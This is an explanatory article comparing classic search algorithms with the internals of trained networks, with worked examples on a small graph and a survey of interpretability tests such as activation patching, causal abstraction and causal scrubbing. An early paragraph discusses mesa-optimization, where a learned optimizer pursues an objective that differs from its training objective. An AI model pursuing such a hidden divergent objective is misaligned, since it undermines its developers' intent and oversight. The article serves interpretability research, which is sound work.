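# Do Trained Networks Run Known Search Algorithms? Comparing Network Internals with Breadth-First Search, Value Iteration and Tree Search

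## Search algorithms and the intermediate results each one stores

A search algorithm finds a route or a plan by examining possible moves in a set order until some sequence of them reaches the goal. Konrad Zuse described one of the oldest, breadth-first search, in 1945, and Edward F. Moore reinvented it in 1959 to find the shortest way out of a maze. A person writes every step of such an algorithm, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network gives good answers on many examples. Some trained networks solve mazes, find paths through graphs or plan moves in puzzles, although nobody gave them a procedure. Is such a network running a search, and if so, which one?

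A network's answers alone cannot show whether it runs a search algorithm, or which one. A network that takes the right turn at a junction in a maze may have searched ahead, or it may have learned a rule of thumb that works in most mazes, such as turning towards the exit. Two different search algorithms will also often pick the same turn, differing only in the intermediate results they store along the way. Researchers therefore take a known algorithm (the reference algorithm), work out which intermediate results it would store at each stage, and look for those results inside the network.

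The question matters partly because of AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, the phenomenon mesa-optimization or learned optimization, and the objective that guides the network's search its mesa-objective. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the objective used in training. In their example, an agent trained on mazes in which every door is red may learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with blue doors. Under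 this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm and not on its behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, since it keeps water in a bottle without searching. Finding search inside a network would still leave the safety question partly open, because Hubinger and colleagues only assume that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

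### Searching forward from the start

A small graph can show how the main reference algorithms differ. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by edges. Here each node is a state, each edge is a one-way move, S is the start and G is the goal.

```
S → A → B → C → G
S → D → E → F
```

The route to the goal is four moves long, and F is a dead end. The only real choice is at S. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) measures how hard such a choice is by its lookahead, the number of steps ahead a solver must search to choose the next move correctly. The paper computes this as the length of the path to the goal or the length of the longest competing path from the start, whichever is smaller. Here the lengths are 4 and 3, so the lookahead is 3. After three steps down the lower branch, a solver has hit the dead end and can choose A by elimination, without having seen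 G.

Breadth-first search keeps a frontier, the states it has reached but not yet expanded. Expanding a state means listing the states one move beyond it. From S the frontier becomes {A, D}, then {B, E}, then {C, F}, then {G}, and the search ends after four rounds. In the textbook version that Poole and Mackworth give in *Uninformed Search Strategies* (2023), the frontier is a queue, and the program expands one path at a time in the order the paths joined it. On the example graph the queue runs [A, D], [D, B], [B, E] and so on. A neural network updates many positions at once, so a whole round is a more natural unit for comparison than a single expansion. Breadth-first search always finds a route with the fewest moves if any route exists, but it can use a lot of memory, since the frontier grows exponentially with the length of the path when every state leads to several others.

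Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another. Its frontier is a stack, so the path added last comes off first. If the search puts A on top, it reaches G without backtracking. If it puts D on top, the stack runs [D, A], [E, A], [F, A], [A], [B], [C], [G]. It backtracks at the fourth of these, when the lower branch has failed and only the alternative at S is left. The memory holds the current path and the untried branches off it, so it grows only in proportion to the path's length. In a graph with loops, this simple version can run forever. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses a version that prevents this by marking each state as visited. From any state it moves to an unvisited child, and if there is none it steps back to the parent. With D first, it visits S, D, E, F, E, D, S, A, B, C, G. Anyone looking for depth-first search inside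 a network would therefore have to look for a set of visited states and a record of the way back, because the stack of untried branches doesn't contain either in that form.

Neither of these two algorithms uses the location of the goal to decide where to look next. A* (pronounced "A star") does. For every path on the frontier it computes

f = cost so far + estimated cost from here to the goal

and expands the path with the lowest f. The estimate comes from a heuristic, a quick calculation such as the straight-line distance to the exit. Suppose that each move costs 1 and that the heuristic gives 3 at A, 2 at B, 1 at C and 0 at G, but 5 at D, because the lower branch leads away from the goal. The frontier after expanding S is then A with f = 4 and D with f = 6. A* expands A, B and C in turn, each with f = 4, and reaches G while D is still waiting. As Poole and Mackworth prove in *Informed (Heuristic)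 Search* (2023), A* returns a cheapest path provided that the heuristic never overestimates the true remaining cost, that every move costs more than some fixed positive amount and that no state has more than a fixed number of neighbours.

A heuristic that never overestimates can still make A* waste effort. With estimates of 2 at D, 1 at E and 0 at F, f would be 3 at all three dead-end states, and A* would expand them before A. None of these estimates is too high, because G can't be reached from D, E or F and the true cost is therefore infinite. A*'s trace thus depends on the heuristic as much as on the graph, so a researcher looking for A* in a network has to guess a heuristic first.

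### Searching from the goal, from both ends, and by doubling

Backward chaining starts at the goal and finds the states that lead to it in one move, then the states that lead to those. The frontiers on the example graph are {C}, {B}, {A} and {S}. The dead end never appears, because nothing on it leads to G. Backward search needs a known goal and a way to list the moves that lead into a state. When both directions are possible, *Search Refinements* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) recommends searching in the direction with fewer branches.

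Bidirectional search runs forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time. In the first round, the forward frontier is {A, D} and the backward frontier is {C}. In the second, they are {B, E} and {B}, so the searches meet at B, and joining the two halves gives the full route. If every state has b neighbours in each direction and the goal is k moves away, one-way breadth-first search takes time proportional to b^k, while two-way search takes time proportional to 2b^(k/2). For b = 10 and k = 6, these values are one million and two thousand. The method requires the two frontiers to meet, which is guaranteed if both searches are breadth-first but not if both are depth-first.

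Reachability doubling, also known as repeated squaring, stores a set of reachable nodes for every node instead of a single frontier. Each set starts with the node's direct successors. In each round, the algorithm expands every set by adding the sets of the nodes already in it.

| Node | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, D | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
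| A | B | B, C | B, C, G |
| B | C | C, G | C, G |
| C | G | G | G |
| D | E | E, F | E, F |
| E | F | F | F |

After two rounds, G is in the set kept at A but not in the set kept at D, so the right move from S is to A. The method is called "repeated squaring" because it can also be written as repeatedly multiplying a square table by itself. The table has a 1 in row i and column j when node j is either node i itself or one move from it, and a 0 elsewhere. Squaring the table and replacing every positive entry with 1 gives the pairs within two moves, and doing the same to the result gives the pairs within four. After k squarings the table covers distances up to 2^k, so a path of 100 moves takes seven rounds, compared with a hundred for breadth-first search.

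The drawback is memory use, since each of n nodes may have to store up to n others, whether or not they are relevant to the route from S to G. Few people would use this method to find one route on an ordinary computer. But it suits hardware that can update all nodes in parallel and networks with a small, fixed number of processing stages. Ma and Sojoudi build a network by hand in which each additional stage of this kind doubles the distance covered.

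### Value iteration

Value iteration comes from the theory of sequential decisions, in which an agent collects rewards and each action may lead to several states with known probabilities. It stores one number for each state: an estimate of the total reward that the agent can still collect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Each round recomputes every number from the numbers of the neighbouring states, by the Bellman update:

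V_new(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γ V_old(s′)]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In a maze every action has one certain outcome, so the sum disappears, and the new value of a state is the reward for the best available move plus γ times the value of the state it leads to.

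Suppose γ is 0.9 and entering G gives a reward of 1. The game ends at G, so the value of G stays at 0.

| Round | C | B | A | S | D, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 |

A fifth round changes nothing. Value has spread outward from the goal by one step per round, and to find the way the agent only has to move to the neighbour with the higher number. At S it can already do so after three rounds, when A has 0.81 and D has 0. (The count assumes that all states update together from the old numbers. A program that overwrites the numbers as it goes, and happens to visit C, B, A and S in that order, finishes in one sweep.)

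These values correspond to the distances that backward chaining finds. A state d moves from the goal has the value 0.9^(d−1), so the distances determine the values and vice versa, and the states whose value first rises above zero in round k are the backward frontier of round k. In a maze with one goal and equal steps, finding such values in a network is evidence for both algorithms. The two algorithms send the agent to different places if entering F also gives a reward of 0.5. Backward chaining from both F and G reaches S through D in three rounds and sends the agent to F, which is nearer. Value iteration also gives S a value through D in the third round, 0.405, but in the fourth it replaces this with 0.729, the value through A, and the agent goes to G.

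Value iteration networks have the Bellman update built into their architecture. A network without that design would have to learn the update during training.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Games such as chess have far too many states for a table of values. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows a tree of positions from the current one, one node at a time, and stores two counters at each node, the number of visits and the number of wins that followed them. In each iteration, the program uses a selection rule to walk down the existing tree, adds a new node at the bottom, plays the game out from there with random or semi-random moves, and then updates the counters on every node along the way back to the top. *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning and games, gives 1,000 to 10,000 iterations as a typical size for one search.

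A common selection rule, UCT, picks the child node with the highest value of

wins / visits + c × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits)

in which the first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves that the program has seldom tried, and the constant c sets the balance. On the example graph, let reaching G count as a win and F as a loss. The first iteration adds A and plays on to G, so A stands at one win in one visit. The second adds D and ends at F, so D stands at none in one. The third and fourth go back to A and add B and C beneath it. S now has three wins in four visits, A three in three, and D is still at none in one. With c = √2 the program does not return to D until the seventh iteration, when the bonus for neglect has grown large enough to outweigh its loss. Once the budget runs out, the usual choice is the move at the top with the most visits, as *Generalized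 Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes it, though other rules exist.

Evidence of tree search would be a set of continuations, with statistics that become more precise as the program revisits the promising ones. Tree search does not advance a frontier at a steady pace, as breadth-first search does, or spread values from a known goal, as value iteration does.

The table puts the algorithms side by side, with d for the number of moves on the path to the goal.

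| Algorithm | What it stores | What changes in one round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Frontier of reached states | Frontier moves one step away from the start | d |
| Depth-first search | Stack of untried turnings, often with a visited set | One state expanded, or one step back | d expansions at best, up to every reachable state at worst |
| A* | Frontier with an f-value for each path | Path with the lowest f expanded | d expansions with a good heuristic, more with a poor one |
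| Backward chaining | Frontier of states that lead to the goal | Frontier moves one step away from the goal | d |
| Bidirectional search | Two frontiers | Both move one step towards each other | About d/2 |
| Reachability doubling | A set of reachable nodes for every node | Each set absorbs the sets of its members | About log₂ d |
| Value iteration | A number for every state | Every number recomputed from its neighbours | d |
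| Monte Carlo tree search | Wins and visits for every node of a growing tree | One node added, counters updated on one path | No fixed number; a budget of iterations |

After two rounds on the example graph, breadth-first search stores {B, E}, backward chaining stores {B}, value iteration has positive values only at B and C, and reachability doubling has already connected S with G. All four algorithms then choose A.

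### Looking for such results inside a network

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are the network's activations. The weights are the same for every maze, so a frontier or a table of values for the current maze has to be stored in the activations. The rule for updating it has to come from the weights.

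How far information can travel in one layer depends on the kind of layer. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits its input into pieces, such as the node names in a list of edges, and keeps a list of numbers for each piece, called its hidden state. In an attention layer, each position computes how much weight to give the other positions it can see, then adds the weighted sum of their contents to its own hidden state. A position can therefore fetch information from the far end of the input in a single layer, as reachability doubling requires. A convolution works on a grid, such as the picture of a maze. It computes each square's new activations from a small patch around it, often three squares by three, and applies the same weights everywhere. With a patch of that size, information moves one square per layer, like the frontier in breadth-first search or value in value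 iteration. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its hidden state from each pass to the next, which gives it something like the repeated rounds of an algorithm. The kind of layer doesn't prove which algorithm a network uses, since a transformer can also search one step per layer.

To find out what a network's activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from them. For example, they might record the activations after the second layer on thousands of small graphs and train the probe to predict whether node B is on the frontier. If the probe succeeds on graphs it has not seen, the activations contain that information. The network may still not use it, and to test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

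The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces some activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If the network then fails, it depended on those activations, but ablation does not show what they did. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, making the ablated part look less important than it was.

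Activation patching is more precise. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the network on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting a few activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, those activations carried information about the difference. Researchers also call this an interchange intervention, and the formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm uses it. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one shows whether they are enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction shows whether the network needs them to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two results can disagree. When an output depends on two components together, restoring only one doesn't recover the right answer, but corrupting either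 one loses it. When either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

On the example graph, activation patching could distinguish backward chaining from breadth-first search. The network would run once with G as the goal, where the correct first move is A, and once with F as the goal, where it is D. A network that chains backward would hold {C} after one round in the first run and {E} in the second, so copying those activations from the second run into the first should change its move from A to D. A network that runs breadth-first search from the start node would hold {A, D} after one round in both runs, so copying those activations should have no effect.

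## The causal test for saying that a network runs an algorithm

Activation patching can show that certain activations affect a network's answer. To conclude that the network runs a particular algorithm, researchers have to correctly predict what each patch will do across many inputs. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such predictions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a network implements an algorithm if the two behave alike under matching interventions.

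### The test on the example graph

Researchers begin by writing the algorithm as a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define this as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes it from the others. For backward chaining, the inputs are the graph and the goal. Let N1 be the node one step back from the goal and N2 the node one step back from N1. To produce its answer, the algorithm keeps stepping back from N2 until it reaches S, and it moves to the last node it passed before S. On the example graph with goal G, N1 is C, N2 is B and the answer is A. (Every node in this graph except S has exactly one predecessor, so N1 and N2 are single nodes and not sets.)

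The next step is to guess an alignment map, which matches each variable to a location in the network. Suppose a transformer reads a list of edges followed by the name of the goal. If it chains backward, the position with the goal's name might retrieve C in the first layer and B in the second. The alignment map would then match N2 with the activations at that position after the second layer.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Here the base is the original graph. The source is the same graph with an extra node H after F, and H is its goal.

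```
Base input, goal G        Source input, goal H
S → A → B → C → G         S → A → B → C → G
S → D → E → F             S → D → E → F → H
```

E is two steps back from H, so N2 is E on the source input. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but sets N2 to E. The predecessor of E is D, and the predecessor of D is S, so the algorithm returns D instead of A. This is the wrong move because D leads to the dead end. The researcher then makes the same change in the network by patching the activations matched with N2 from the source run into the base run. If the network now moves to D, it has made the mistake that backward chaining predicts. If it still moves to A, the hypothesis has failed under this alignment map, although another map might succeed.

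In general, if v is a variable of the algorithm and h the activations matched with it, the test requires that

network(b, with h from s) = algorithm(b, with v from s)

for every base b and every source s. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network if the correspondence is exact and each variable has its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets. Neurons that match no variable drop out of the comparison. Their definition compares the values of all the variables after an intervention, but most experiments compare only the final answers.

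### Accuracy over many pairs

A single pair is weak evidence, especially this one, because D is also the correct move on the source graph. The network might have finished its search by the second layer, in which case the researcher has copied the decision to go to D rather than the node E. The researcher can distinguish these two possibilities by using source graphs in which the ends of the two branches are exchanged.

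```
Crossed source, goal after F     Crossed source, goal after C
S → A → E → F → G                S → A → E → F
S → D → B → C                    S → D → B → C → G
```

With the goal after F, N2 is E but the correct move is A. The network would move to A on both the base and the source, but after the swap the algorithm answers D. If the network also answers D, which is correct for neither input, the result is much harder to explain in another way. With the goal after C, N2 is B and the correct move is D. In this case, the swap should leave the answer on the base at A.

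The table gives the answers of three imaginary networks on the base graph after the swap. The networks differ in what the copied activations contain: the node N2, the move the network has already chosen, or a breadth-first frontier in which each node is tagged with the first move that led to it.

| Source of the copied activations | Algorithm's answer | Network storing N2 | Network storing its chosen move | Network storing a tagged frontier |
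|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended graph, goal H | D | D | D | A |
| Crossed graph, goal after F | D | D | A | D |
| Crossed graph, goal after C | A | A | D | D |
| The base input itself | A | A | A | A |
| Agreement with the algorithm | | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. A network in which the copied activations had no effect would answer A every time and also score 50%, so a score of 50% here is no evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

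The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If the only sources were the base itself and the extended graph, the network that stores its chosen move would score 100%. If the only sources were the base itself and the crossed graph whose goal comes after F, the breadth-first network would score 100% when tested as a backward chainer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that when base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

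For very small problems, researchers can try every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues did this for a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes and four places there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. They built a network by hand to solve the task, and it agreed with the algorithm on all of them. Graphs quickly become too numerous for this, so researchers take a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies a standard bound to the problem, under which about 740 random pairs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 4,600 to within 2 points. The bound doesn't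 hold if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee also recommends stating which inputs and interventions the score averages over, because a score for a different mix supports a different claim.

Trained networks rarely reach 100% agreement on complex tasks, and very different failures can produce the same average. Suppose a network agrees with backward chaining on 90% of pairs. It might fail at random, or it might chain backward on short routes and use a rule of thumb on every long one. In the second case, "backward chaining up to a certain lookahead" would be a better description than "90% backward chaining". The theory allows measures other than the average, and some researchers use the worst disagreement instead, which would reveal the failure on long routes.

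It may also be possible to write a more complicated algorithm that reproduces the network's errors exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the simpler, imperfect match can still be the better explanation, for example because it predicts more. That seems right for a network that makes occasional errors, but it is less convincing when the errors follow a pattern, because the algorithm then has to explain the pattern too.

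### Variables in neurons and variables in directions

Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has its own neurons. But in the imagined transformer, the activations at the goal's position may store both the goal's name and N2 across the same neurons. Swapping the activations of a few neurons would then move part of each fact.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two hidden neurons. It takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its neurons compute

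h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. The network is always right. The obvious hypothesis is that h1 stands for p and h2 for q. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and swap p. The algorithm now has two 1s and answers "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, which adds up to 1.54, so it answers "false" and the test fails.

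But the weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden activations back, one coordinate is exactly p and the other exactly q. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, a total of 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network therefore represents p and q as directions in activation space rather than as individual neurons. When an algorithm matches a network only after a change of coordinates like this one, the relation is called a distributed abstraction.

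Nobody knows the right rotation of a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, learns it from examples:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations by the current rotation.
2. Overwrite a chosen number of the base's coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
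4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the two agree more often, and repeat.

The network's weights stay fixed, and only the alignment map changes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Their main hypothesis was that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For this algorithm, the best rotation of the first layer reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, so the older test would have wrongly rejected the algorithm. An alternative hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the last step, scored about 50% even with a learned rotation.

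A search over many possible rotations may also find one that works by accident. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore ran the method on an untrained network with random weights, which solved the task no better than chance. The search could not raise the alignment score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score is therefore stronger evidence if the same search fails on a random network of the same size. Researchers also usually restrict alignment maps to rotations or other linear functions, because unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

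The method scales to language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to test whether a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether a change to a variable has the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing concentrates on changes that should have no effect. The research group Redwood Research introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher again matches parts of the network with the variables of a proposed explanation, and then makes two kinds of replacement:

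- Where a part matches a variable, its activations come from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
- Where a part has no role in the explanation, its activations come from any random input.

The procedure works back from the output and makes these replacements at every step, so one run may combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

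On the example graph, the swap from the crossed source with the goal after C belongs to the first kind. N2 is B on both inputs, so backward chaining predicts no change, and any change is evidence against that explanation. Causal scrubbing would never make the swap from the extended graph, because N2 is E there and B on the base. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that the method uses the algorithm only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. It therefore can't show that changing N2 to E sends the network to D. But it randomises everything the explanation leaves out, so it is better at catching explanations that omit something important.

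Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. An explanation with two claims about how the network does this preserved 88% of the network's performance, and adding a third claim lowered the figure to 72%. This happened because a more detailed explanation permits more replacements, any of which can lower performance. In a two-layer language model that continues repeated text, a simple account of the mechanism preserved 35% of performance, and an account with several extra pathways preserved 86%. One of the researchers later commented that the main contribution had been negative results like these, which led the group to give up interpretability research a few months later.

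Scrubbing cannot distinguish between two variables that always vary together in the data. If every graph had B after A and E after D, as in the original graph, then N2 would be B exactly when the correct move was A. Scrubbing would accept "the network stores N2" and "the network stores its move" equally. Telling them apart would require a dataset that includes crossed graphs, where this pairing doesn't hold.

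### How detailed the algorithm has to be

Causal models can describe the same process in more or less detail, and a less detailed model is easier to match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The full model has a variable for every comparison. Leaving out the comparisons gives a model that records only the list after each pass. Merging the passes gives a model that only turns an unsorted list into a sorted one, which fits every correct sorting program, including those that never swap neighbours.

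Path-finding has the same problem. A model that takes the graph and the goal as input and outputs the correct first move is a causal abstraction of every network that always picks the right move. Adding the variable "G is reachable from A" helps very little. Breadth-first search establishes this when it searches the upper branch, backward chaining when it reaches A, and reachability doubling when G enters the set kept at A. A network running any of the three could therefore pass an interchange test on this variable with 100% accuracy.

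A claim that a network runs breadth-first search must therefore concern a variable that rival algorithms don't compute. The set of states exactly two moves from the start, {B, E} on the example graph, is a good candidate because neither backward chaining nor value iteration computes it. Bidirectional search does compute it, because its forward half has the same frontier after two rounds. The two algorithms differ in the next round, when breadth-first search goes on to {C, F} but the two halves of bidirectional search have already met at B. Distinguishing value iteration from backward chaining requires a graph with two rewards, such as the earlier graph with a second reward at F.

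A test that is too detailed can also mislead. For example, a test for the textbook queue [B, E], in that order, would fail on a network that advances its frontier one step per layer but doesn't store the order.

A network can pass the causal test for a variable when it has stored only the information needed to compute that variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found an example in BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using distributed alignment search, they found a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with 100% accuracy. They then split the same activations into one part for each word's identity, with 97 to 98% accuracy. The network had apparently stored the two words but not yet worked out how they were related. In the hierarchical equality network, a similar attempt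 to split the variable for the first pair failed, which suggests that the network had computed whether the pair matched. A path-finding network could likewise pass a test for "the branch that leads to the goal" while storing only the facts that a later layer uses to work out the branch.

### Weaker and stronger evidence

Many studies of path-finding networks don't run a full interchange test, and a few go beyond it. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The hypothesis being tested is that the network runs backward chaining on the example graph.

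| Evidence | On the example graph | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | The network moves from S to A | Every correct path-finder does the same |
| A decodable variable | A probe finds B in the activations | The network may not use it |
| The right order of appearance | Probes find C after one layer, B after two and A after three | The sequence may be a by-product of another computation |
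| Steering | Pushing the activations in the direction for E changes the move to D | The push may act on the move directly |
| Interchange | Activations from many sources change the move as the algorithm predicts | The match may be spurious, or a rival algorithm may fit as well |
| Prediction from weights | The weights show how each layer finds a predecessor, and so where the network will fail | The account may leave out weights that matter on other inputs |

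The ranking applies when each kind of evidence concerns the same variable. A steering experiment on a frontier that only one algorithm has can be stronger evidence than an interchange test on a variable that all the algorithms share.

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe can establish only the first condition. The third suggests a test that needs no intervention. If the probe finds E on a graph where the node two steps back is really B, a network that chains backward should then make the wrong move. Wrong moves that match the probe's wrong readings are better evidence than the probe's accuracy on problems the network gets right.

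Steering shows that some direction in the activations controls the answer, and researchers have used it to redirect the plans of networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Sutter and colleagues separate directions that distinguish kinds of input, which a probe finds, from directions that change the output when someone pushes along them, which steering finds. These need not be the same direction. An interchange intervention connects the two more closely, because the new activations come from the network itself, running on a real input. Even so, Sutter and colleagues found that passing the interchange test is necessary but not sufficient for saying that a network runs an algorithm, including when the alignment map is linear.

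The test is also limited in practice because, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, the researcher must write down a complete algorithm before studying the network. If the network uses a procedure that nobody has thought of, the textbook candidates may all fail, and the researcher will not learn from the test what to try next.

A network's weights can show what it computes on every input, not only the tested ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a hand-built network in which one neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2) and another computes max(0, x2 − x1). Their outputs are equal only when x1 equals x2, so the weights show that the pair detects equality for all inputs. The weights of trained networks are rarely this easy to interpret. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality give no insight into whether it implements the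 algorithm.

When the weights can't be read, the closest substitute is to test the alignment map on unfamiliar inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a learned map may hold only for the narrow set of inputs used to learn it, and that this risk grows as the methods for finding maps become more powerful. They also describe work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on new variants of a task. For a path-finding network, a researcher could learn the map on ten-node graphs, freeze it, and repeat the swaps on twenty-node graphs.

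## How a causal match can be spurious or not unique

If the alignment map is flexible enough, a network can pass the interchange test for an algorithm it doesn't run. Under stricter maps, several algorithms may still fit the same network perfectly.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, without restrictions on the alignment map, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. As in distributed alignment search, the map translates activations into new coordinates and back, but it need not be a rotation. The theorem assumes that

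- there are only countably many inputs, as there are with texts and digital images;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper includes a proof that an untrained transformer almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption about answers can fail if a narrow final layer leaves a language model unable to output some words, but this seems to be rare.

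The example graph shows how the proof works. The network can use any method, as long as it always picks the right first move on graphs with one goal. In backward chaining, the variable N2 is the node two steps back from the goal, and in value iteration, the variable V2 is the table of values after two rounds. The base is again the example graph (S → A → B → C → G, with the dead end S → D → E → F). The source adds a node H after F and makes H the goal.

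On the source graph, N2 is E, and V2 is 1 at F, 0.9 at E and 0 elsewhere. As before, setting N2 to E on the base graph makes backward chaining return D. Swapping in the source's V2 affects value iteration differently, because value iteration keeps recomputing every value from the base graph's reward.

| Round | C | B | A | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (copied from the source) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
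| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D looks better than A for two rounds, but then the false values die out and the answer returns to A. (A program that stopped after round 4 would still answer D, so the reference algorithm has to include a stopping rule.) To match backward chaining, the network must therefore switch to D after the swap. To match value iteration, it must stay with A. The proof constructs a map for each case:

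1. The map gives the activations new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the input. Such a choice exists because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers.
2. A coordinate that identifies the input also determines every variable an algorithm would compute from that input. The first coordinate can therefore stand for N2 or for V2.
3. Swapping the first coordinate produces a mixture in which one coordinate identifies the source and the rest identify the base. No real input has these coordinates, so the map can translate them into any activations that are not already in use.
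4. For backward chaining, the map picks activations from which the network moves to D. For value iteration, it picks activations from which the network moves to A.

Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives 100% interchange intervention accuracy with both algorithms. For algorithms with more variables, the proof goes layer by layer. The network never computes what happens after the swap, because the map already contains the algorithm's answers.

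The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether they can be learned. They returned to hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair fell sharply in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network makes the comparison. With a non-linear map, itself a small reversible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the learned maps were too small to do what the theorem allows.

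A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the model should output "Juana". The algorithm stores one fact, whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

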